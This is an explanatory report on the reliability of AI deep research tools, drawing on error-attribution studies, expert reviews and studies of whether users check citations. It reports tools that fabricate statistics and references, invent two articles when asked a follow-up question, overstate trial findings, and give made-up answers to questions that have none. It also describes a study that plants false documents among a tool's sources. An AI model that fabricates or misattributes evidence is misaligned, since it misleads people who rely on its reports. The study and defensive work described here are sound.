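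Of AI-Q's final-report errors, 84.7% began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, and nearly all the rest were citation mistakes by the orchestrator. MS-Agent's errors were split almost evenly between the orchestrator and the reporter, and some of its reports cited the agents' notes by internal codes that mean nothing to a reader. All of TrajectoryKit's errors began at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that didn't contain it.

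AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, yet it was blamed for few of the final errors. One reason is that many of its sentences never reach the report. Another is that the search for blame starts at the report, works backwards, and stops at the first agent that fails its own test. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator drops its citation, the orchestrator gets the blame and the invention isn't counted. So 84.7% probably overstates how many of the reports' problems a better orchestrator would fix.

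Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on all 50 English tasks. The first gave the orchestrator the copied snippets in place of the researcher's notes. The second instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Each change raised citation recall, the share of sentences with adequate citations, from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so either gain could be partly due to chance. The quality score barely changed.

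The instruction may also have raised the share of the orchestrator's errors that involve incomplete citations or uncited input, which seems to have gone from about 22% to 47%. Uncited sentences fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation mistakes of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Readers can easily spot a missing citation, but they have to open the source to find that a citation is incomplete.

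### Facts that disappear between agents

Hirsch and colleagues start from sentences that an agent wrote, so their test can't count facts that the agent left out. Two studies of other kinds of agents suggest that agents can leave out a lot.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examined agents that pass on rules they have worked out. All six models it tested lost information at the handover. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss went away when the agents wrote each summary from the full record. This fits the gain from giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets, although that gain was much smaller.

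In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents that each held part of the evidence discussed an issue over several rounds. By the end, the groups had lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the most important facts. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% after a full discussion, compared with 19.2% after the same number of rounds without interacting. Research subagents normally report to an orchestrator and don't debate each other, so they may lose less. But a reader can't tell from the report alone that a subagent dropped a fact, and would have to compare the subagent's notes with its sources to find it.

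### Run records rebuilt from commercial products

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, came closer to testing the products that most people use. They reconstructed the runs of five commercial tools from the steps shown on the tools' web pages, and also tested an open-source system from Salesforce. They selected the 100 questions to be hard, taking 75 on which two other agents had hallucinated most and altering the other 25 so that they had no answer.

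Software split each run into single claims and actions, then checked the claims against the pages the run had retrieved. A claim counted as fabricated if nothing in the recorded run supported it, and as misattributed if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did.

| Tool | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Ignored evidence (score from 0 to 1) | Parts of the question never addressed |
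|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% |

A reader who has only the report may not be able to tell a fabricated claim from a misattributed one, because the cited page contains neither. With the run record, the reader could correct the citations for misattributed claims by finding the pages that do support them. Misattributed claims made up about half of Gemini's bad claims and a third of OpenAI's.

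The ignored-evidence score is higher when a run retrieves relevant material and then uses less relevant material instead. Zhan and colleagues also grouped the retrieved passages by content. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the tools left 74% of the large ones unused and 84% of the small ones, which contain points that few passages make. All six tools were more likely to leave out the small groups. In the bus example, such a tool would be likely to drop evidence like the audit of winter battery range, which only one city had carried out.

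These percentages aren't omission rates. The software counted a group as used only if it could match one of the group's passages to a supported claim, and even a good report leaves out a lot of relevant background. Someone has to read an ignored passage to decide whether it mattered, and the run record makes that possible.

On the questions with no answer, Gemini never reported that there was none, and OpenAI's tool reported this for 28%. Qwen and Salesforce did much better, at 72% and 80%, but they got none of the answerable questions right. The commercial tools often made up a final answer in runs that had been free of errors until then. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* describes a similar failure, called synthesis hallucination, in which an agent fills gaps in its evidence with weakly supported text. The report would contain only the confident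 answer, so a reader would have to check the record of the run to see the fruitless searches that came before it.

Zhan and colleagues blame much of the trouble on early errors that later steps build on. In the Gemini and OpenAI tools, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. But only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim, so errors carried forward this way can't account for most of the bad claims in the table.

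The rates also depend on how much the products display. Some claims that look fabricated in OpenAI's runs may be mistakes in the reasoning summaries, or may rest on a page that the product didn't show. On two standard fact-checking tests, the software's claim checker was right 95.2% and 87.3% of the time. Two people also labelled 20 complete runs, but the team used their labels to improve the software, so the labels aren't an independent test of the final version.

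### Mistakes behind correct answers

An error during a run doesn't always lead to a wrong result. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 465 short-answer questions to two open-source agent frameworks, each with three models, and collected 2,790 run records. Experts marked the passages where an agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected its route to the answer. They didn't count failed searches or guesses that the agent later dropped.

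They found at least one such error in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. Someone reviewing only the final output would pass all the runs with right answers, and a person who wanted only that one answer would lose nothing. The errors matter more to a company deciding whether to use the tool for hundreds of questions, because an agent that guessed right once may guess wrong the next time. They also matter in long reports, where a mistaken intermediate claim can end up in the text.

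Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours finding these errors, which comes to at least 45 minutes per record, even though two models had already flagged possible locations.

Models did poorly at finding the errors alone. GPT-5.4 received the question and full record for each of 1,000 runs and identified the first error in 14.9% of them. Wang and colleagues then built a system called DRIFT, which lists an agent's claims, checks the evidence for each and tracks where the agent reuses them. With DRIFT, GPT-5.4 found 63% of the marked passages in the easier records, up from 34%, and 36% in the harder ones, up from 23%. This supports Rasheed and colleagues' view that a record organised around claims is more useful than a log of actions. Even so, the best version of DRIFT found the first error in only 24.1% of the runs, so a user who received the raw record would probably need a lot of time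 to learn much from it.

### False documents among the sources

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a tool's sources include a document that looks credible but is wrong. For each of the 100 tasks in Du and colleagues' benchmark, they chose one conclusion that they had confirmed was false using authoritative sources. They tested Gemini Deep Research and two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models.

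A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just mentioned, quoted or refuted it. A model judge made this decision and agreed with people on 99.7% of 300 reports. Such high agreement is plausible because the judge had to look for only one known conclusion.

Without the false documents, no report adopted any of the false conclusions. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of the open-source systems' reports did. Three documents raised this to 61.0%, and adding more didn't raise it further. Placing the documents at the top or the bottom of the search results made little difference.

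| Condition | Open-source average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents | 61.0% | 54% |
| Source with high apparent authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Source with medium apparent authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Source with low apparent authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Presented as a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Presented as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

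Zhu and colleagues couldn't change Google's search results, so they gave Gemini the documents through the feature that lets users add their own sources. A tool might reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to an unknown web page, so 54% isn't a good estimate of how often Gemini would be misled by a false page it found itself. The fall to 8% for sources with low authority suggests that Gemini takes into account who published a document, at least when the difference in authority is obvious.

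The timing of the false documents mattered most in the open-source tests. When they arrived at the start of a run, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 44.2% when they arrived during the research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Agents that saw a false document earlier had time to find evidence against it. A reader with the run record could therefore check which pages the agent opened last and whether it searched again afterwards, information the report wouldn't include.

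Zhu and colleagues also tried two kinds of check on DeerFlow. Before the run, they instructed it to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it. After the run, a second agent with search access checked the report claim by claim.

| Check | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Before the run | 37–57% |
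| After the run | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both checks helped, and a user could type the first one into any of the commercial tools. With one model, though, using both gave a worse result (62%) than using either alone. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

The models could recognise these documents as false when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with access to search had judged to be false, and three of those models also ran the research agents. But the models often didn't check documents in the middle of a research task, which suggests that a tool should check a source when it first reads it.

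### What neither the report nor the record shows

The tests by Hirsch and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues both compare claims with what the run retrieved, so a report that faithfully repeated a false document would pass both. It would also pass a reader's citation check, because the cited page would say what the report claimed. Even a reader with the record of the run would need outside evidence to find the error, and a second search might return the same false page.

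The record is also little help in identifying evidence that the tool never found, unless the reader knows the subject well enough to notice which searches it didn't run.

Adding a reviewer agent doesn't remove these limits. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they can check that a report is consistent but tend to miss errors introduced earlier.

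### What remains unknown about the commercial tools

Hirsch and colleagues' test needs the exact text that each agent received. Google and OpenAI don't provide this text, even to developers, so only the companies can run the test on their products. Anthropic traces its agents' runs, but its engineering post doesn't give error rates by stage.

It is therefore unclear whether the orchestrator would also be the main source of errors in Anthropic's Research, where the subagents return summaries much as AI-Q's researchers do. OpenAI launched its tool as a single model, with no handovers between agents. A single agent can still lose information when it rewrites its own draft or when software shortens its history, but no published test measures how often this happens in ChatGPT.

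Zhan and colleagues' rates are the only ones here for whole runs of commercial products, but they apply only to hard questions and to the parts of each run that the company displays. Grok doesn't display its planning stage. The false-document study didn't test either kind of check on Gemini, so it didn't measure whether a careful instruction at the start would have reduced the 54%.

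## What experts found when they read whole reports

Outsiders can't see most of what a commercial tool does during a run, but a reader who knows the subject can still find some mistakes in its report. Several researchers and journalists have therefore given complete reports to professionals and specialists. Some readers praised the reports highly and some found serious errors, occasionally in the same report. Their judgments depended largely on whether they assessed only the writing and coverage or also opened the sources.

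### Nineteen professionals and two tools

In February 2025 Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, asked his readers for difficult questions from their fields. Nineteen took part, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer, a medical researcher and a middle school teacher. Each received two reports on their question, one from OpenAI's tool and one from Google's, without knowing which was which.

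Sixteen of the 19 readers preferred OpenAI's report to Google's. Seven rated OpenAI's at or near the level of an experienced professional. A majority thought a person would need at least 10 hours to produce something comparable, including four who estimated a week. Nobody estimated a week for a Google report, and two thought a person could match one in 30 minutes.

One participant, the retired architect Rick Wolnitzek, asked OpenAI's tool for a building code checklist for a 100,000-square-foot educational building. The tool worked for 28 minutes, consulted 21 online sources and wrote 15,000 words. Wolnitzek called the result "better than intern work" and estimated that a person would need six to eight hours or more to produce it.

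Lee also reports that the tool found the website of the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, but some of what it needed was behind a paywall. It instead used documents that public bodies had posted, including a three-page extract from the Arkansas education department, a Nevada county's table of plumbing fixtures, a California page on school toilets and a summary of code changes from a city in Washington State. A reader who followed the links would probably find what the report claimed. But building rules vary by place and change over time, so a checklist with material from four states could easily include a requirement that doesn't apply to the building.

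The preference for OpenAI's tool is fairly reliable even with so few readers. If the two tools had been equally good, a split of 16 to 3 or wider would occur less than 1% of the time. The professional-level rating is much less certain, because seven out of 19 is consistent with a true share of about 19% to 59%. Each question also had only one reader, so a generous rater and a very good report would look the same. Google's reports tended to be shorter, and some readers may have preferred longer ones.

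The estimates of hours also need some care because they measure how long a person would take to write that particular report, when three pages might have met the same need. In *First impressions of the new Gemini Deep Research (with 2.5 Pro)*, a researcher complained that both Google's and OpenAI's tools are verbose and should do more to follow requests for short reports. Reading Wolnitzek's checklist would take about an hour, not counting the time to check it.

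Other early users were impressed too. Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value* compared OpenAI's tool to a new employee at $200 a month, and One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research* presented it as proof of how powerful a focused agent can be. But Kucharski's *The shallowness of Deep Research* put current systems' scientific work at the level of "a rather lazy – and ultimately unsuccessful – PhD applicant". These are individual writers' impressions, best read as examples of how differently informed people can react to the same kind of report.

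### Ratings that leave out the sources

Lee asked his readers to compare the reports with the work of people in their field. In describing his method, he doesn't mention anyone checking the citations. The descriptions of two more formal tests, which had fewer raters but more reports, don't mention citation checks either. In *DRBench Pro*, PhD-level raters scored reports from six agents. *QUEST* (2026), which introduces a new research agent, includes a ranking by people who didn't know which system had written which report.

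| Test | Raters | Reports | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI | 19, one for each question | 38 | Preference, level of work, hours a person would need |
| *DRBench Pro* | 10, with three for each question | 72 | Breadth, depth, overall quality |
| *QUEST* | 4 | 400 | Readability, insight, coverage, following instructions |

The *QUEST* ranking is useful because it covers recent versions of the products. Its four raters gave OpenAI's tool, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an average rank of 1.83 out of four, and Google's, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 2.09. The new agent came third, so its developers probably did not tilt the test in their own favour. But a report could rank first on every listed criterion even if a fifth of its citations were unsupported.

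A single overall grade doesn't show whether the rater checked the report's links. Raters may open a link unprompted, and some experts will recognise a false claim without one. A few of Lee's readers noticed that their reports left out recent events such as Donald Trump's election, although the tools could search the web.

Some panels do score references. In *DeepER-Med*, a medical comparison that covers OpenAI's tool and two rivals, raters judged whether references were relevant, along with answer accuracy and three other qualities. That is an improvement, but a relevant reference may still not support the claim, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing system.

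*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similarly favourable result in contract law. Law professors compared AI answers with answers from other law professors and generally preferred the AI's. They chose the answer they thought would be better for students, and the researchers did not score correctness against a known standard, so the study doesn't show how often the answers were wrong. It also tested answers for students rather than long research reports.

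### Specialists who checked the references

In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (2025), Ong, Merle and colleagues tested four tools in their own speciality by asking for a review of oculomics, the study of what the eye can reveal about diseases elsewhere in the body. Gemini's review was well structured but shallow, and Perplexity's was too general to be much use. Manus, a general AI agent, appeared to cite nearly 300 papers, but many were missing from its reference list. OpenAI's tool did best, so the researchers gave its unedited review to experts and non-experts, who read it independently.

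The non-experts struggled to tell the report from a human-written review. The experts were also impressed, and one thought it would "probably be readily accepted in a mid-tier journal". But they found references to articles that don't exist, invented articles under the names of real researchers, and real articles with slightly altered titles. The report also described clinical trials that never took place and falsely stated that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval.

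A reader with no medical training could have caught the invented articles by looking them up. The claim about approvals is harder to check, because a statement that something doesn't exist often has no source to look up. Ong had co-written a survey of AI devices for analysing eye images, so the team was well placed to see the mistake, which the non-experts missed.

Ong and colleagues also noticed that citations became scarcer towards the end of longer reviews, so someone who checks the first few pages and skims the rest may overrate the review. Listing relevant papers in the prompt reduced the number of invented references, but it takes a specialist to write such a list.

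*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares three authors with the oculomics paper, describes a dermatology test that found similar errors. Keplinger and colleagues had five tools write a literature review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's tool were identifiable, and about 70% were completely correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool and Perplexity's, roughly half the references had fake authors or titles. Even in the review by OpenAI's tool, more than half of the cited statements contained a subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source.

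That is far above the one in five unsupported citations that automated tests found for OpenAI's tool. Part of the gap is probably due to strict scoring, since one small error anywhere in a statement was enough to count. A specialist can also see when a sentence misinterprets a study's result or takes it out of context, which software that looks for a matching passage may miss. *DEER* likewise notes that model judges may miss errors that take subject expertise to spot. The dermatology test covered only one field, so the true figure for OpenAI's reports in general could be well below half.

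Experts have also found accurate reports. Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's tool to identify new biomarkers (measurable signs in the body) that predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. The tool asked which cancers and biomarkers they had in mind, then produced a table of evidence in less than eight minutes. The researchers checked every citation and all the content against the original publications and found no errors.

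The tools also did reasonably well at parts of a systematic review, in which researchers search for every study on a question under fixed rules. Wong and colleagues describe a test by Loke and colleagues that used a published review of the risk of short-sightedness as the reference answer. OpenAI's and Perplexity's tools could identify studies that met the criteria and extracted descriptive information from them fairly accurately. None of the tools could carry out a real meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results statistically, and they often left out or invented entries in summary tables.

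The products have also scored well in patient education. Wong and colleagues compared 11 chatbots on common questions about the lung disease sarcoidosis. The deep research versions of ChatGPT and Grok, along with Perplexity, got the highest scores on standard questionnaires for judging health information, but their answers required a university-level reader. In a test on knee ligament surgery, OpenAI's tool scored 4.0 for completeness against 3.2 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but its text was also much harder to read.

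### What a handful of readers can establish

One confirmed case proves that a tool can invent a clinical trial, so a test by three or four specialists is a good way to discover kinds of error, especially those no automated checker looks for. Such a small test is a poor measure of how common the errors are, though. If half of all reports contained a serious error, a researcher who examined only one would still find a clean report half the time, so a doctor can't use the immunotherapy table to judge what to expect from the next report.

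The tool may do better on a subject that hundreds of free articles cover than on oculomics, a small, new field with few landmark papers. Experts can also miss errors outside their expertise. Ong's team could correct a claim about medical devices, but might not have caught mistakes in a report on the economics of eye screening.

Most of these panels can't be repeated. The *QUEST* researchers used the current products because older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no longer available through the tools' ordinary interfaces. An expert test from 2025 describes a product that people can no longer use, so the new version can't be run beside it to measure the improvement. *From Process to Evidence* describes a similar problem in legal AI, where studies appear slowly, measure different tasks and each cover particular tools at one moment.

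### Japan's smartphones, from the table to the survey

Evans questioned a figure in OpenAI's sample report that gave iOS a 69% share in Japan. The figure is wrong, and a reader can trace it to the correct one. It comes from a table of smartphone adoption by country, which gives Android the other 31% and lists Statcounter and Statista as sources.

Since Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for over a year, the figure may be an old one that the tool presented as current.

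Statista makes readers register or pay to see its data. Evans got access and found that the figures came from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which put Android at 63% and iOS at 36%, close to the reverse of the report's split. The tool may have mixed up the two columns, but that alone would have put iOS at 63%, not 69%.

Kantar's figures have problems too. They move by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, and the mix of phones people own doesn't normally change that fast. The Japanese regulator's survey that Evans eventually found is a better guide, with about 53% Android and 47% iOS.

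The sample report put the iPhone's share in Japan about 22 points too high and named the wrong market leader. A company that relied on it would think Japan had more than two iPhones for every Android phone, when the survey found slightly fewer iPhones than Android phones. The company might well build its app for the wrong system first.

The question's ambiguity made the mistake easier to make. "Adoption" can mean phones sold, phones in use, share of web traffic or share of app spending, and each has a different answer. Evans thinks a language model is good at working out which of these the user probably means, but bad at retrieving the exact number. An analyst would have settled on one meaning and looked for a source that measures it, but nothing in the report's table suggests that the tool did so.

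Evans concludes that the number of mistakes in a table hardly matters, because a reader who knows there are some can't trust any of it. A tool that went from 85% to 91% correct would be no more useful to him. He sees the same problem in ten pages of prose, although readers can use much of the prose without relying on an exact figure. He checked only one number closely, because it was easy to test, so his essay doesn't give an error rate. But it does raise the question of how carefully OpenAI had checked a report it was using as an advertisement.

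### Second-hand sources and missing papers

In the oculomics reviews, OpenAI's tool sometimes paraphrased earlier review articles instead of reading the studies they described. The links work and the articles contain the claims, but any mistake in an article carries over into the new report, and the reader gets a reviewer's interpretation of a trial instead of its results. Ong and colleagues also found that the tools favoured mainstream and commonly cited ideas. A newcomer would have no reason to notice, since these are the ideas they are most likely to have heard of.

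Experts often traced missing sources to paywalls. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, leading scientists assessed an AI-written review of cross-education, the effect in which training one arm or leg also strengthens the other. The review looked good at first but worse on closer reading. All the scientists thought the references were the weakest part. The model had drawn mostly on free articles and almost entirely neglected papers in subscription journals.

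The scientists put much of the blame for this on how journals sell access, not on the model. That is fair, but the reader still gets an incomplete review. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Cottrill Research quotes the commentator Jordan Harrod's view that the websites that block AI companies tend to be more authoritative, so the tools end up with lower-quality sources.

Cottrill's own reviewer, who compared the tools with research reports she had written herself, took a more favourable view of the pages Gemini did find. She judged most of them solid, although a few links didn't exactly match the text. Gemini tended to miss material a click or two below the surface, such as transcripts of interviews, investor talks and government contracts. A client who had never worked with such material would not know to ask for it.

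Spotting what a report left out usually requires a list to compare it with. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* made that comparison for research on AI in dental implants. Using the same search terms in the same medical database, the researchers found 124 articles and ChatGPT's tool found 114. The tool reported 13 eligible articles, but its table listed only 11. All 11 were real, though one didn't belong because it mentioned AI only in its introduction. When the researchers asked about the missing two, the tool made up two articles.

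Asking a follow-up question is a natural way to check a report, but here the answers contained errors that weren't in the table. General language models have done worse at this kind of search. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, the best of six models found 13 of 18 relevant articles and added one that didn't exist.

### Confidence beyond the evidence

A report can cite the right paper and still overstate its findings. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* examined draft updates to treatment guidance for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Its reviewers counted 62 errors in the drafts by a GPT model and 36 in those by a Gemini model. Both models tended to describe modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". Gemini was more prone to this and often presented treatments from early-stage trials as standard.

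Gemini's figures were also more accurate. It reported 20 of 23 trial outcomes correctly (87%), while GPT reported 16 of 26 correctly (62%). GPT took the wrong data from studies in 15 places and invented 12 studies. A doctor who checked only the numbers would therefore have trusted Gemini more, and might then have accepted its premature conclusions. The test may be only indirect evidence about deep research tools, but following a link is unlikely to reveal this kind of exaggeration, since the trial exists and the treatment did have some effect.

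OpenAI acknowledged this weakness on its launch page, warning that the tool often failed to convey uncertainty and might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours. On the same page, it promised reports "at the level of a research analyst", a job that probably requires both skills.

OpenAI supported its promise with an internal test in which experts in various fields judged that the tool had automated several hours of difficult manual work. In the same test, a task's economic value predicted the tool's failures better than the number of hours the task would take a person. This is some evidence that the tasks the tool struggles with are different from the ones that take people a long time. OpenAI didn't publish how many experts took part or whether they checked the sources.

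In June 2025, Anthropic reported that people testing early versions of its research agents noticed the agents consistently chose content farms, websites that publish text designed to rank highly in search engines, over better sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic was already using a model judge with source quality among its criteria, but it credits the human testers with spotting the pattern. It then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which it says "helped resolve this issue", but it gives no before-and-after figures.

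OpenAI expected the tool's problems at launch to improve quickly. In later updates to the announcement, the latest from February 2026, it reported wider access, more queries, a visual browser and the option to restrict searches to trusted sites, but gave no measurement of how well the tool now weighs its sources or expresses doubt. Wong and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the latest models had largely stopped inventing references but still made subtler errors, such as attaching real references to claims they don't support. They cite no test of this improvement.

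The evidence for Google's tool is slightly better. In the false-document test by Zhu and colleagues, it rarely accepted a false conclusion from an obviously weak source. It could still accept one from a content farm that looks like a research institute.

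## Whether users check what they are given

The specialists in the last section found invented studies because they looked up the references. OpenAI's workplace guide likewise tells ordinary users to validate key claims and inspect the citations when a report is ready, and to check the citations again before sharing it outside their organisation. It also tells them to read the sources themselves, especially before making a decision, publishing anything or relying on the report for a high-stakes topic.

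Users may do much less than this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Skipping checks saves time and does little harm when a tool is as reliable as a calculator, but it is a mistake when errors are common. In tests from 2025, about one in five citations from OpenAI's tool didn't support the claims they were attached to.

The evidence below is indirect because it comes mostly from people using chatbots, AI search engines and the summaries at the top of Google's results, which give much shorter answers than deep research tools.

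### How often people open the sources

The largest set of click records comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. In March 2025, 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages, or about 130 times. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

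Pew looked only at the next page each person visited and at no more than three links per summary, so it missed some clicks. It also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some of those summaries may have changed. Even if the true click rate were several times higher, it would still be low. But the typical summary was only 67 words long, and many of the searches were probably about unimportant things.

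Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment with 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choice and received ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants could hover over a citation's number to see its web address.

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Hovering over a citation counted as checking it but showed only the address, so the share of answers that anyone compared with the cited page was probably even lower.

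People check more when someone is watching. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Venkit, Laban and colleagues held 90-minute video sessions with 21 people who had or were working towards a doctorate. Participants asked technical questions from their own fields and questions on debated topics, and compared one of three AI search engines with Google. The researchers asked them to think aloud and encouraged them to click on links.

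| Search engine | Sources hovered over per question | Sources clicked per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Bing Copilot | 2.10 | 0.76 |
| You.com | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Google | 11.81 | 3.80 |

Venkit and colleagues take the gap between Google and the rest as a sign that people trust the AI engines' choice of sources. This is only partly convincing, because Google users usually have to click a result to get an answer at all, and the AI engines cited only three sources on average, so one click covered about a third of them.

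Participants' own opinions made a larger difference than the choice of AI engine. They clicked on an average of 0.48 sources when a question leaned towards a view they already held, and 1.72 when it leaned the other way. If users of deep research tools behave similarly, they will be least likely to catch errors in reports that confirm what they expected.

### Whether an irrelevant citation still raises trust

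Ding and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers with citations scored higher than those without, and five citations scored no higher than one. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. According to their abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random.

The detailed results support this less clearly. Participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations the participant had checked. Those answers with random citations averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

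The researchers also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If each person's ratings were even moderately correlated (above about 0.26), the difference between having citations and having none would no longer be significant in the main test.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where people typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models side by side and chose the one they preferred. Answers with more citations tended to win. If the researchers measured differences in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal rival would win about 55% of the time.

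They then used a language model to check whether the cited pages in about 800 conversations supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations probably also makes more claims, and voters may have liked it for that reason. Length had an even larger coefficient, 0.334. Still, if voters had been opening the links and penalizing answers for bad ones, the two kinds of citation should have had quite different coefficients.

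The sources voters prefer are also a poor guide to quality. With the number of citations held constant, voters favoured answers that cited social media and community blogs and tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why voters favoured answers that cited social media such as TikTok.

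People who prefer answers with many citations could choose less reliable answers as a result. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, OpenAI's models produced the most citations, and GPT-5 Mini, which attached citations to 1,272 passages, had the lowest support rate of any commercial model. Companies also use pairwise votes like these to train their models, so a model could learn to add citations because people like them.

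### Do researchers judge citations better?

Researchers seem to judge citations more critically than the general public does. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site similar to Search Arena but for questions about scientific literature, collected votes from 102 researchers. They clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim, and answer length affected their votes less than half as much as it affected those of Search Arena's public.

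Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for the length and content of the answers and for which models wrote them. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an answer with one standard deviation more diverse sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. A set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level judges showed the same pattern, and those judges also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

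This looks like the opposite of the Search Arena result, but the two may be compatible. Miroyan and colleagues counted how many sources an answer cited. Hou and colleagues held the diversity of sources constant, so in their analysis a higher count mostly means citing the same sources more often, which researchers may find repetitive. Hou and colleagues' judges could also open the cited sources, but the votes don't show how many did.

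*OmniScientist* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for literature reviews, which resemble deep research reports more than short answers do. When voters chose between two reviews, the number of citations had an almost decisive effect, especially when one review had far more than the other. Reviews that cited a few well-chosen works often lost, which the researchers attributed to a bias towards apparent thoroughness.

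### What workers say about checking

Clicks and votes don't show why people do or don't check what they are given. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

In their written answers, 23 people said they checked the sources the AI cited, while 114 said they compared its output with something else, such as an official manual, a web search or their own knowledge. These counts aren't rates of checking, because many of the tasks, such as writing an email, involved no citations. But they suggest that people who check often look somewhere other than the AI's links, which gives them a better chance of noticing what it left out.

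Participants gave several reasons for thinking critically or not doing so.

| Reason | People who mentioned it (of 319) |
|---|---|
| **For:** avoiding harmful consequences | 116 |
| **For:** improving the work | 74 |
| **For:** learning a skill | 13 |
| **Against:** trust in the AI | 83 |
| **Against:** not knowing how to improve the output | 72 |
| **Against:** difficulty judging the output | 58 |
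| **Against:** a trivial task | 55 |
| **Against:** lack of time | 44 |
| **Against:** someone else's job | 11 |

The statistical results are consistent with the comments of the 83 people who mentioned trust. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that a person reported thinking critically about the task. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to judge the output raised the odds by about 36%. The type of task (creating something, finding information or getting advice) made no significant difference.

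Participants also reported that evaluating the work took less effort with AI than without it in 55% of examples, and more in 16%. Where they reported less effort, AI may have helped them evaluate, or they may have evaluated less. The survey can't distinguish these cases, and it relies on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### From short answers to long reports

Someone who waits 20 minutes for a report on a merger has more reason to check it than someone who asks Google when a shop closes. Lee and colleagues' results partly support this, since avoiding harm was the most common motive for thinking critically. One pharmacist double-checked a document she had written with ChatGPT because she could have been suspended over a mistake.

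But important work is often rushed. A sales representative in the same survey used AI to meet a daily quota and risked losing his job if he missed it. He said he had little time to think about the results. A deep research user who starts a run to save time before a deadline is in a similar position.

High stakes don't guarantee that people will notice an error, either. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) gave people medical questions along with a deliberately incorrect AI summary, and their answers became less accurate. The questions weren't about the participants' own health, though, and the paper acknowledges that people might take more time over something that affected them.

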